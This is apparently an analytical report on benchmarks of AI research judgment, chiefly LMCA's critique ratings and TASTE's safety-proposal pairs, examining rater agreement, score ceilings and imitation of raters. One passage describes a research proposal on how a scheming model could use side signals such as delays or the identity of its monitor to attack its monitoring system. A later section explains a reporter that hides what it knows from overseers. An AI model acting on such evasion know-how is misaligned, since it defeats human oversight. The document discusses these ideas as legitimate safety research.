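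The LMCA part of the index tests only how well models judge arguments, but the dataset can also test how well they write them. The team asks one model to write a new critique of a position, then shows a second model the rubric and the existing critiques with their expert ratings and asks it to rate the new critique. The announcement describes the resulting ratings as fairly accurate. The team hopes to add such a measure to the index, which would bring the index closer to what a researcher does.

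Index scores had risen steadily, with no sign of levelling off by August. The trend line follows models that were their company's most capable overall at release. By extending it, the team roughly estimates that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027, meaning that the best models will score too close to the ceiling for the benchmark to distinguish them well. This estimate is based on less than two years of data and depends on the ceiling being 85, which is also an estimate.

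Opus 5's 73.6 was the highest score in the August results, but newer models may score higher. ARC Prize's *Results*, a leaderboard for a set of abstract puzzle benchmarks, includes three major models released in November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2.

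## How well do models predict which safety research proposals researchers prefer?

LMCA tests judgments of arguments, but researchers also have to judge plans, and a poor choice of project can waste months. Each of the 92 items in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a pair of AI safety research proposals, and a model has to predict which one an experienced researcher scored higher. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, got 60% of the pairs right. Guessing would get 50%, and *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would get 77%.

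### Where the proposals come from

The team started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical AI safety research. It asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work backwards from the proposals to questions that might have motivated them. The team then threw out questions that were vague, missed the point of the original proposal or gave away its key idea, and added some of its own. The final set had 45 questions.

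Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, in batches of four. Opus 4.6 also rated the proposals, and the best in each batch was kept. A model then scored the remaining 20 on how closely they resembled any of the 93 human proposals, because the team had found that resemblance correlated with quality. Using these scores and some human feedback on variety, an AI agent picked three varied proposals that scored high on resemblance. The selected proposals, 135 in total, were then rewritten to make them denser.

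A "schemer" is an AI that secretly works against its operators. One of the 45 questions is what research would help anticipate a schemer's attacks on the system that monitors it, when nobody has designed tests for those attacks. One proposal is titled "Do Observable Scaffold Side Effects Actually Help Attackers?". In current tests, the attacking side gets a written description of the monitoring system, but a model running inside the system could also notice other things, such as delays or signs of which model is monitoring it. The project would compare attacks by a model that has only the description, one that also has transcripts of its earlier sessions, and one that also knows the system's true settings. If even the true settings don't help, the extra information is harmless, at least for this kind of attack. Raters judge the plan before anyone knows what the experiment would find.

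Baig and colleagues also have a little evidence on how model-written proposals fare in a real selection. In December 2025, they entered two proposals from a different model-based system in the fellowship's first selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written either.

### What the model graders may have removed

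Researchers saw only three of every 80 proposals that Opus 4.6 wrote. This probably makes TASTE harder for models, although that is an inference, not a claim by Baig and colleagues. Most of the proposals that Opus 4.6 could tell were bad had been removed before researchers saw them. The remaining differences in quality are therefore more often ones that Opus 4.6 missed, and other models may well miss many of them too. Similarly, a university that admits students by exam score may find that the scores hardly predict anything among the students it admitted.

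If this is right, a model that scores low on TASTE could still be useful for sorting unfiltered proposals, many of which would be obviously bad.

### From ratings to 92 pairs

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. Each question had three proposals, and four of the researchers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 meant something a research trainee might suggest over lunch, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. The researchers also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, six alone and four in discussion.

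Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if it passed three filters:

- One researcher had scored both proposals and reported strong confidence on both after discussion.
- That researcher's overall scores for the two differed by at least 2 points.
- Neither proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

The two proposals in a pair can answer different questions, since all scores are on the same scale. The first two filters, which the team chose because they raise agreement between researchers, left 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, which can easily happen when a researcher gives a proposal an extreme score, because it is then at least 2 points away from many others. The third filter cut the set to 92 pairs, 18 on the same question and 74 on different questions. Only 50 of the 135 proposals appear in these pairs.

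The correct answer for each pair is the preference of the researcher whose scores passed the filters. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers and another supplied 27. Four of the ten researchers supplied none. TASTE therefore mostly measures how well a model predicts two people, much as LMCA mostly measures agreement with Emery Cooper.

### The scores

For the main results, a model reads both proposals and the rubric the researchers used. It predicts which proposal a particular researcher scored higher, and gives a short justification and a probability. The team asks about each pair in both orders, with and without the motivating questions, and averages the probabilities into one prediction. In a second version, the model gives its own opinion of which project is stronger instead of predicting a researcher's.

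The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for nine of the 19 models. The last column leaves out pairs that contain any of the four most common proposals.

| Model | Predicting the researcher | Own opinion | Predicting, 52 pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 60 | 52 |
| Grok 4.5 | 58 | 50 | 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 62 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
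| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 47 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 50 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 45 | 27 |

The models' ranking has little to do with general ability. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, did better in the first column than Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August 2026. The ranking also depends on how the task is worded. When the models gave their own opinions, Opus 5 gained 11 points and overtook Fable 5.

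### How much does 60% show?

A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually miss 50% by a few points. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{92}}\approx 0.052$$

or about 5 percentage points. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and all the other models as within two standard deviations of it. But two standard deviations above chance is 60.4%, so Fable 5 is right at the edge too.

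Fable 5 also has the highest score of the 19 models. If all 19 guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60% on average. The models' scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is very close to what guessing would produce. The main results therefore don't establish that any of these models can do the task.

The real uncertainty is larger than 5 points because the pairs share proposals. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them can get up to ten pairs wrong, which would lower its score by up to 11 points. Haiku 4.5 apparently benefited from this overlap, since its score fell from 56% to 40% on the 52 pairs without those four proposals. Fable 5 still scored 62% on those pairs, though with so few pairs the standard error is 7 points.

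On those 52 pairs, some models did much worse than guessing. Opus 4.6 got 29% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 27%, about three standard errors below chance, and all 19 models averaged about 44%. Guessing would rarely produce scores as low as those two, so some models seem to have consistent preferences that run against the researchers'. Filtering by Opus 4.6 could have this effect, especially on Opus 4.6 itself. But the labels come mostly from two researchers, so the models may just tend to disagree with those two in particular.

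The gap between models and researchers looks better supported, at least on the full set. The 77% estimate for researchers uses 85 pairs, because the other seven ended in ties. It ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the third filter happens to remove. Baig and colleagues also give a more conventional figure of 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. On the 52 pairs without the four common proposals, the researchers' estimate falls to about 70%, only 8 points above Fable 5. With so few pairs, a gap that small is weak evidence of a real difference.

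The researchers also had an advantage in this comparison, because they had discussed the proposals with a partner while the models worked alone. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed with each other at a rate close to chance.

### More reasoning, a rubric and examples

Fable 5 does better on TASTE when it reasons for longer, which is the best evidence that it has some real ability on the task. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. In a harder format, where the model scores each proposal without seeing the other, accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. It also improved clearly on the 52 pairs without the common proposals. A lucky final score wouldn't by itself explain a similar rise in both formats.

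These tests all use the same labels, though, so they aren't independent confirmations. Fable 5 was the only model that improved with effort in both formats. If someone picks the model with the highest score at maximum effort, its scores at lower effort will tend to look worse even if effort makes no difference. Extra effort also generally helped less when models gave their own opinions. Fable 5's improvement is probably real, but it needs to be tested on new pairs.

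Baig and colleagues also varied the information they gave the models, using researchers' scores and comments on proposals for other questions as examples.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |

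The rubric helped all five models, though it helped Kimi K3 by only a point. When the team added examples to the rubric, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved and Opus 5 got worse. Kimi K3's 66% is higher than the 60% in the main results. The team still chose the version with only the rubric because, with examples, models often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to measure general research judgment, but 60% isn't the highest score a model achieved.

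### Sensitivity to order

Some models change their answer when the same two proposals appear in the opposite order. For the most sensitive model, its predicted probability moved by 25 points on average. For Fable 5 it moved by about 4, no more than when the model answered the same question again in the same order.

Models that were more sensitive to the order of the two proposals tended to score lower (correlation of −0.46 across 19 models). This is weak evidence that order sensitivity causes low scores, partly because the scores already average each model's answers over both orders. A model that can't tell which proposal is better will be easily swayed by their order, so order sensitivity may just be a sign of that inability.

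### Over-weighting the question

Models did especially badly on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 got 69% of the different-question pairs right when it could see the questions, but only 31% of the same-question pairs. The 19 models averaged 33% on the same-question pairs. Other researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of these pairs, so the pairs weren't unusually hard for people.

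Baig and colleagues think that the models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question. The rubric asks raters to ignore this because all the proposals answer their questions well enough. The models saw the same instruction, but 42% of their justifications for same-question pairs rested mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, against 5% for different-question pairs. (Fable 5 did the classifying.)

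The team tested the explanation by hiding the question. Five leading models' average accuracy rose by 17 points on the same-question pairs and didn't change on the other pairs. This supports the explanation, but with 18 same-question pairs, a 17-point gain is only about three more correct answers per model. The five models also reached only about 47% with the question hidden, so hiding it removed a bias but didn't reveal any skill.

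It isn't obvious why this bias should push scores below chance. If answering the question well were unrelated to quality, a model that gave it too much weight would score around 50%. One possible explanation is that the proposals that follow the question most closely are also the most predictable. In one recorded discussion, a researcher complained that a proposal was "just executing the prompt" and preferred a less obvious one.

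Fable 5's 69% on the different-question pairs is the main reason the team gives for thinking future models could close the gap with researchers. It is more than three standard errors above chance and much more impressive than 60% overall. But it is the highest of many results across models and subsets, and it fell to 61% when the team hid the questions.

### Importance and novelty

Bad labels also don't seem to be the main cause of the models' mistakes. If they were, the models should do much better on pairs where other researchers agreed with the label. Fable 5 got 64% of those 63 pairs right and Kimi K3 got 57%, while both got 56% of the 16 pairs where other researchers mostly disagreed with the label. Sixteen pairs are too few for a precise comparison, but both models made many mistakes even where other researchers agreed with the label.

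To look for other biases, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable (easier for a small team to finish) and which was more novel. They then compared these answers with the models' own preferences and with the researchers'. These are the ranges of correlations across the five models:

| Attribute, as the model rates it | With the model's preference | With the researcher's preference |
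|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly preferred the proposals they considered more important, but their judgments of importance were barely related to the researchers' choices. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel, while the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own choices. Both the models and the researchers preferred the less tractable proposal, perhaps because ambitious projects are harder to finish.

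Models may therefore recognise something the researchers valued and still fail to use it. A model that is right 60% of the time has a correlation of only about 0.2 between its verdicts and the right answers, so its novelty ratings alone might predict the researchers' preferences better than its verdicts do. Baig and colleagues found these correlations after the fact on the same 92 pairs, so anyone relying on novelty would first have to check it on new pairs. Even then, the rest of the field might not share the two researchers' liking for novelty.

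### Related tests of newer models

The August results cover models up to Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026. Later studies of research judgment use different tasks, but some find similar patterns. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and some current results, then compared the direction each model chose with the one the human authors had written down. The models differed from the authors in consistent ways that mostly held when the prompt changed, and different models shared some preferences. This fits the below-chance scores on TASTE, which also suggest that models have preferences of their own and aren't just guessing. Trehan and Chopra don't count these differences as mistakes because they don't treat the authors' choices as objectively correct.

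Newer models also have trouble choosing among their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to propose five small experiments based on a recent paper and rank them before anyone ran them. Three AI auditors later judged the results. The models' top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke couldn't show that it did so more often than the experiment the model had written first.

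Models do much better when they can see results as they go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) let models design one experiment after another on a fixed machine learning problem, while a separate model wrote the code. Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and easily checked results, whereas a model on TASTE has to choose between two plans without seeing any results.

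## Can experts' ratings stand in for the right answer?

Experts' ratings can stand in for a right answer only if they depend mostly on the text rather than on who read it. The usual check is to have several people rate the same items independently. If their ratings differ widely, a model that doesn't match one person's rating may not have made a mistake. LMCA does fairly well on this check. In TASTE, the researchers' first preferences between proposals hardly agreed, and agreement became clear only in a small part of the data.

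### How closely LMCA's raters agree

Three of Emery Cooper's colleagues have rated enough of the same critiques to be compared with GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper. Cooper and colleagues scored each of the three as if they were a model, using the custom weighted loss, where lower is better.

| Expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
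| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three came between a fifth and a third closer to Cooper's ratings than GPT-5 did. The difference is clear for Oesterheld, but Kastner's margin of error slightly overlaps GPT-5's. The comparison uses Cooper's ratings from before she made any corrections, so it probably understates how closely the experts can agree. The team still concluded that the top models were starting to approach expert performance.

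In the test with 52 critiques, four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. The team used the same loss to measure how far each person's ratings, before and after the long discussion, were from the average of everyone's final ratings.

| Ratings | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
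| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

Before the discussion, the expert furthest from the average on the 23 shared critiques was about as far from it as GPT-5 was. On the full set, every expert was already closer to the average than GPT-5.

The table slightly understates how far each expert is from the average, because the average includes that expert's own final ratings. When four people rate a critique, one person's distance from the average of all four is three quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. Correcting for this would raise the largest final distance on the full set from 0.069 to about 0.09, still far below GPT-5's 0.169.

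Cooper's ratings improved before anyone discussed them. Her first ratings were 0.123 from the final average, and after she double-checked most of them, the distance fell to 0.077. She could see the best models' ratings while she did this, but the team's impression was that rereading helped much more than seeing the models' ratings. Many errors in a single rating therefore seem to be oversights that a second look can fix. This matters because over half the critiques in the current dataset have only one rating.

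Elsewhere in the dataset, Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest models. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it misses any that she and the models share. It may also pull the ratings slightly towards the models'.

### What the raters could not settle

Three large disagreements survived the meetings. In one, the raters had interpreted a text differently and continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

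Another disagreement was over the critique that uses two people without legs to argue that lack of money restricts freedom. All four raters gave it full marks for centrality, but Cooper rated its strength at 0.30 and the others at 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83. Her overall rating was 0.35, and theirs were between 0.70 and 0.78. The 2025 model rankings by ranking error used only Cooper's ratings, so on this critique they would have favoured a model that agreed with her rather than with the other three experts. The current index uses the average of the experts' ratings, which is about 0.63 here.

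The last of the three concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners shouldn't override it. Four experts rated this critique 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about how far the proposal already took the objection into account. Anyone who proposes moving families by force presumably knows that this limits their choices, so pointing it out may add little. But the proposal gives no reason why equality should outweigh that choice, so the critique may expose a real gap.

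Across the dataset, differences of interpretation were the biggest source of disagreements that were hard to resolve. For example, one position is a blog post with several claims that could each be its main conclusion, so the importance of a critique depends on which one the rater picks. Vague critiques that hint at a good objection without quite making it cause similar disagreements, and models often write them. Large disagreements about correctness were usually easier to settle, because raters had often just estimated the proportion of true claims by eye and got it wrong.

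When two raters scored a critique's strength between about 0.2 and 0.8 and their ratings differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes couldn't find any concrete reason for the difference. They usually could explain the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.1. So a model that gives 0.55 where an expert gave 0.4 may not have made any error that the expert could point to.

Disagreements about philosophical conclusions caused much less trouble than disagreements about what a text meant. This gives some support to rating arguments instead of conclusions, and suggests that clearer and more detailed positions would improve agreement. Cooper and colleagues add that different raters might have given a different result.

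### Agreement on research proposals

The researchers who rated proposals for TASTE agreed far less. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair for the same question. Before discussion, these preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

The table shows percentage agreement on proposals that answer the same question, by how confident the first researcher was and how far apart their two scores were.

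| Confidence | Any gap, before discussion | Any gap, after | Gap of 2 or more, before | Gap of 2 or more, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 | 53 | 52 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 | 50 | 45 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 | 46 | 83 |

Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which went from 53% to 49%. Agreement rose only for strong-confidence preferences, from 59% to 68%, and fell for the rest. Talking to a partner may have mainly helped researchers notice which of their preferences were solid. For example, someone who discovers that they misread a proposal may keep the same ranking but report less confidence in it.

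The 83% in the last column comes from only 18 comparisons. For proposals that answer different questions, agreement after discussion was 79%, counting only comparisons with strong confidence and a gap of at least 2 points. The benchmark combines both kinds of pair, and estimated agreement is 77% once the team limits how often each proposal appears.

This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. The team chose its filters because they raised agreement, then measured agreement on the same ratings. It also collected ratings for another 24 questions, but from only four of the ten researchers and with a slightly different method of generating the proposals. Agreement on that batch was much lower, and the team left it out of the benchmark.

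For every researcher who had strong-confidence preferences after discussion, outsiders agreed with those preferences more than with the original ones. But for the researcher who supplied 38 of the 92 answers, agreement rose only from 59% to 62%, which is a further reason for caution. Both figures include pairs with a one-point gap, so agreement on this researcher's benchmark answers may be higher.

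### Two ways of counting

Suppose Ana gives a 4 to one proposal and a 2 to another that answers a different question. The obvious way to check her preference is to see whether someone else who scored both also preferred the first. Baig and colleagues got their figure of 83% this way, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

For their main estimate, they instead draw each proposal's score separately from people who rated it but didn't discuss it with Ana. If Ben gave the first proposal a 3 and Carla gave the second a 2, the pair counts as agreement. If Carla gave the second a 4, the pair counts as disagreement, and if she gave it a 3, they drop the pair as a tie. Repeating this over the possible raters gives 77% agreement.

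The second method covers almost all the pairs, but its scores reflect the experts' strictness as well as their preferences. Ben may be a harsh marker and Carla a generous one, so their scores can favour the other proposal even if both would have agreed with Ana's preference. Baig and colleagues therefore think that 77% is slightly too low. However, leaving out the seven ties inflates the estimate, since models have to answer every pair. Counting the ties as half right would give about 75%.

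In the comments on Baig and colleagues' announcement, a reader objected that only the researchers had been able to discuss their judgments. One of the team agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion of a proposal in about ten minutes.

### Why researchers disagree about proposals

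The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 summarise the disagreements, draw up a list of causes, and assign one main cause to each of 129 disagreements.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
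| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and missing knowledge of earlier work account for 32% of the disagreements. More time, better writing or a well-informed colleague could fix most of those. The two most common causes account for 44% and are harder to remove. One is that researchers disagree about whether a technique will work outside the laboratory. Those who expect it to fail won't change their minds just because a colleague is more hopeful, and only an experiment could show who is right. The other is that researchers give different weights to novelty and importance, which may not be a mistake.

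Two researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether attacks that break a model's safety training leave detectable traces. One complained that it was "just executing the prompt". His partner liked it because it was a simple first step that later work could build on. After their discussion, they understood each other's reasons but still ranked the proposals differently, although she moved closer to him by scoring the two leading proposals equally.

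Baig and colleagues suggest that future studies have researchers judge proposals in their own narrow specialities, where their expectations should be better informed. This might reduce the 23%, but it would have less effect on the 21%.

### How high a perfect judge would score

LMCA's current score is 100 times the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts'. Noise in the experts' ratings lowers the highest correlation any model can reach, and a simple calculation shows how.

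Suppose an expert's rating $r$ of a critique is the critique's true quality $t$, meaning the rating that a perfect judge would give, plus an error $e$ that has nothing to do with quality:

$$r=t+e,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(r)=\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(e)$$

The reliability $\rho$ of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from quality. Nobody can observe $t$, but a second expert makes it possible to estimate $\rho$. If the second expert's errors are about as large as the first's and independent of them, then quality is the only thing that makes the two sets of ratings rise and fall together:

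$$\operatorname{corr}(r_1,r_2)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)}=\rho$$

A perfect judge reports $t$ itself. Its correlation with one expert's ratings is

$$\operatorname{corr}(t,r)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(t)\operatorname{Var}(r)}}=\sqrt{\rho}$$

If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.72, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate at $\sqrt{0.72}\approx 0.85$ with either expert's. The correlation between the experts is lower because both experts' ratings contain errors.

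The figure of 0.72 only illustrates the formula, and Cooper and colleagues may have used a different method to estimate the ceiling of roughly 85. In their 2026 announcement, they say they estimate it from inter-rater agreement but give no formula. Epoch AI traces the estimate to the roughly 50 critiques that four to six people rated. In the 2025 paper, the team treated the average final rating in the 52-critique test as the truth and scored that average against Cooper's ratings, as they would score a model. By this method, the best achievable custom loss was 0.126 against her first ratings and 0.079 against her double-checked ones. GPT-5's loss against her first ratings was 0.206.

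An estimate from so few critiques is imprecise. If two experts' ratings of 52 critiques had a correlation of 0.72, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about 0.56 to 0.83, and the ceiling could be from 75 to 91. Using four to six raters narrows this range, but the critiques attack only 19 positions, so they aren't fully independent, which widens it.

The ceiling also depends on how many people rated each critique, because averaging cancels out some of their errors. If one rating has a reliability of 0.72, the average of four independent ratings has a reliability of about 0.91, which would put the ceiling at about 95. The ceiling for the 52 critiques with several raters would therefore be too high for the many that only Cooper has rated.

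The calculation also assumes that experts don't make the same errors. Suppose quality accounts for 60% of the variance in ratings, a bias that all the experts share for 12%, and independent errors for the other 28%. Two experts' ratings would still have a correlation of 0.72, so the formula would put the ceiling at 85. But a perfect judge of quality would score only about 77, because it wouldn't share the bias. A model that learned to predict both quality and the bias could reach 85.

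### Correction or conformity

When raters discuss their ratings, they may correct each other's mistakes, or they may just give in. The LMCA team tried to keep raters from giving in by telling them to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself, and the three disagreements that remained suggest that raters felt free to hold out. But a rater can't always tell whether they changed a rating because a colleague's point was convincing or because they were tired of defending a lone opinion for hours.

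The LMCA test can't separate the two effects, because the raters discussed the critiques with each other and the team then measured agreement among those same people. TASTE separates them better because it compares each researcher with people who weren't in the same discussion. If partners had merely copied each other, their agreement with the other pair shouldn't have risen.

Baig and colleagues also tried averaging partners' scores from before the discussion, which would capture any benefit of combining two opinions. Agreement with the other pair was 57% with averaging and 68% for strong-confidence preferences after discussion. This suggests that discussion itself increased agreement, but each figure comes from only about 50 comparisons, so the difference could be chance. The LMCA team could run a similar test by splitting its raters into two groups that discuss the same critiques separately.

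### Raters with similar backgrounds

Agreement between raters is weaker evidence when the raters have learned to think in similar ways. Six people rated critiques for the 2025 version of LMCA. Four of them wrote the paper and had worked together on the rubric and the dataset. Their agreement shows that a small group can apply the rubric consistently, but a group of academic ethicists or political theorists might apply it differently, especially to critiques that appeal to intuition.

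TASTE's ten researchers came from the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre. Some had been through the Anthropic Fellows Program, and all were asked to judge proposals as a mentor in that program would. A 5 on the rubric meant the sort of idea that would make a good post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers may not represent the wider field. A proposal that this group finds unpromising could still appeal to safety researchers who work mainly on theory.

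Under both rubrics, raters are also meant to consider what other people would say. When a critique includes a claim that something is intuitive, LMCA's raters combine their own reaction with a guess about the average person's. Researchers using TASTE's rubric were meant to concentrate on questions where an experienced researcher in the area would agree with their preferences. These instructions make ratings less idiosyncratic, but they also discourage unusual judgments that later turn out to be right, which can be especially valuable in research.

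### What filtering for agreement removes

TASTE's filters leave out most of the preferences researchers expressed. After discussion, both researchers had a preference in 285 comparisons of proposals that answer the same question. Only 58 of these involved strong confidence, and only 18 of those 58 also had a gap of at least 2 points.

The team has good reason to filter out pairs on which researchers agree with each other no more often than chance. When a model disagrees with one researcher on such a pair, the team learns almost nothing. Adding hundreds of these pairs would make the benchmark larger without making it more informative.

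But people who choose between projects rarely need help with the clear cases. They spend most of their time on proposals that are similar in quality or that their colleagues strongly disagree about. Even if a model had matched the researchers' 77%, that would have shown only that it can predict preferences that one researcher held strongly. The filter left 16 disputed pairs, but these are too few to test judgment on contested proposals, and no one knows which side was right.

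LMCA keeps its contested critiques but reduces each one to a single number before scoring a model. The critique of the ethnic housing quotas gets an average rating of 0.42, which makes it look as if everyone finds it mediocre.

### Keeping the disagreement

That average leaves out a useful disagreement. The experts who gave the critique 0.13 and 0.70 had different views about how much the position already conceded. Someone revising the proposal could learn that some readers will want an explicit defence of relocation, while others will think the objection has already been answered. The critique of approval voting has an average that is not much lower, about 0.32, but this average summarises the ratings well because all four lie between 0.27 and 0.35.

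The same choice arises with earlier datasets of argument quality. In many of those that Cooper and colleagues review, including several from IBM's Project Debater, crowd workers gave a short argument a single quality rating or chose the better of two arguments. A single score per argument is convenient for training and testing, but using one means treating every difference between readers as an error. If readers differ because of their values or background knowledge, their ratings also contain information about whom the argument will persuade and why.

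A benchmark could preserve that information by asking a model to predict the whole range of experts' ratings, or to explain which interpretation would lead to a low rating and which to a high one. A model that predicted a wide spread for the housing critique and a narrow one for the voting critique would show an understanding that a single average can't measure. LMCA records each expert's ratings separately and keeps the originals when someone revises them, so the team could already try this on critiques with several raters. Critiques that only Cooper has rated would first need more raters.

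## Does a high score show good reasoning or a good imitation of the raters?

Suppose two models take a test of 100 yes-or-no items and get a point each time they match the human raters, who answered 85 of the items correctly. One model, the reasoner, judges every item correctly, so it disagrees with the raters on the 15 items they got wrong and scores 85. The other model, the imitator, predicts the raters' answers perfectly without assessing the items themselves, so it scores 100.

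The two models give the same answers on 85 items. They differ only on the items the raters got wrong, and the imitator scores higher on every one of those. More items of the same kind wouldn't help, because the raters would get about the same share of them wrong.

Real models fall somewhere in between, which makes their scores hard to interpret. Suppose the raters got 15 of the 100 items wrong, and a model agrees with them on 75. If the model shares none of their mistakes, it is right on those 75 items and on the 15 the raters got wrong, for a total of 90. If it shares all 15 mistakes, it is right on only 60. A score of 75% is therefore consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 60% to 90%.

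In practice, the imitator's advantage is smaller because no model can predict a random slip. If ten of the 15 mistakes came from tiredness and five from a habit, such as going easy on a familiar type of objection, a model could learn to predict only those five. The best realistic imitator would then score 90, compared with the reasoner's 85. The more of the raters' mistakes are systematic, the more imitation raises the score. This matters for LMCA because any habit of Emery Cooper's could affect nearly the whole dataset.

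### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a similar problem in AI alignment several years before these benchmarks existed. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the camera would still show what looked like the diamond after the real one was gone. To predict that picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and the problem is how to train the reporter to reveal it.

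Two very different reporters would do equally well if trained the obvious way, on simple cases in which people know what happened. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Their answers match in simple cases because the person is right. When tampering fools people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

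Christiano and colleagues point out that simulating a human is in some sense the correct way to produce the training labels, since humans produced them. If people label any case wrongly, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. Even if every label is correct, the two reporters fit the training data equally well, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

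The comparison with LMCA isn't exact. The diamond is either in the vault or not, and people can produce as many simple cases as they like. But few critiques in LMCA are as clear-cut as the two about Aunt Dahlia. A model that has never seen LMCA's ratings has also had little chance to learn how Cooper in particular rates critiques. It could still share mistakes common among people like her, because it learned from text they wrote. The worry becomes more serious once developers train models on the ratings.

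A human simulator may not be detectable from general properties of its answers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or change when the predictor's internal state changes. A reporter that considers only what people can see should do badly on both measures. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible situations that fit the video. Its answers would vary a lot without revealing what the predictor has worked out. For a benchmark, it is probably more promising to look for items on which a reasoner and an imitator would give different answers.

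### Surface cues

A model can also score well without reasoning or knowing anything about the raters, by relying on surface cues such as style, length or apparent authorship that correlate with quality in a dataset. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that LMCA has such cues. Model-written critiques, which make up about half of the 2025 version, are disproportionately weak. Long critiques that the team wrote, in a distinct style, are almost always strong. The team suspects that a model could do well "in meaningless ways" just by picking up on these differences.

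Raters can notice the same cues. Except in some early ratings, they don't see a critique's source, but the style often makes it obvious that a model wrote it. If a rater expects little from such critiques and marks them down slightly, the ratings are biased, and a model that learns the cue will reproduce the bias.

How much a cue can raise a score depends on the scoring rule. The current rule, correlation across the whole dataset, can reward cues heavily. In the table's example, both critiques of position A are weak and model-written, while both critiques of position B are strong, long and team-written.

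| Critique | Expert | Model that uses only the author | Model that gets each pair backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A, second | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, first | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
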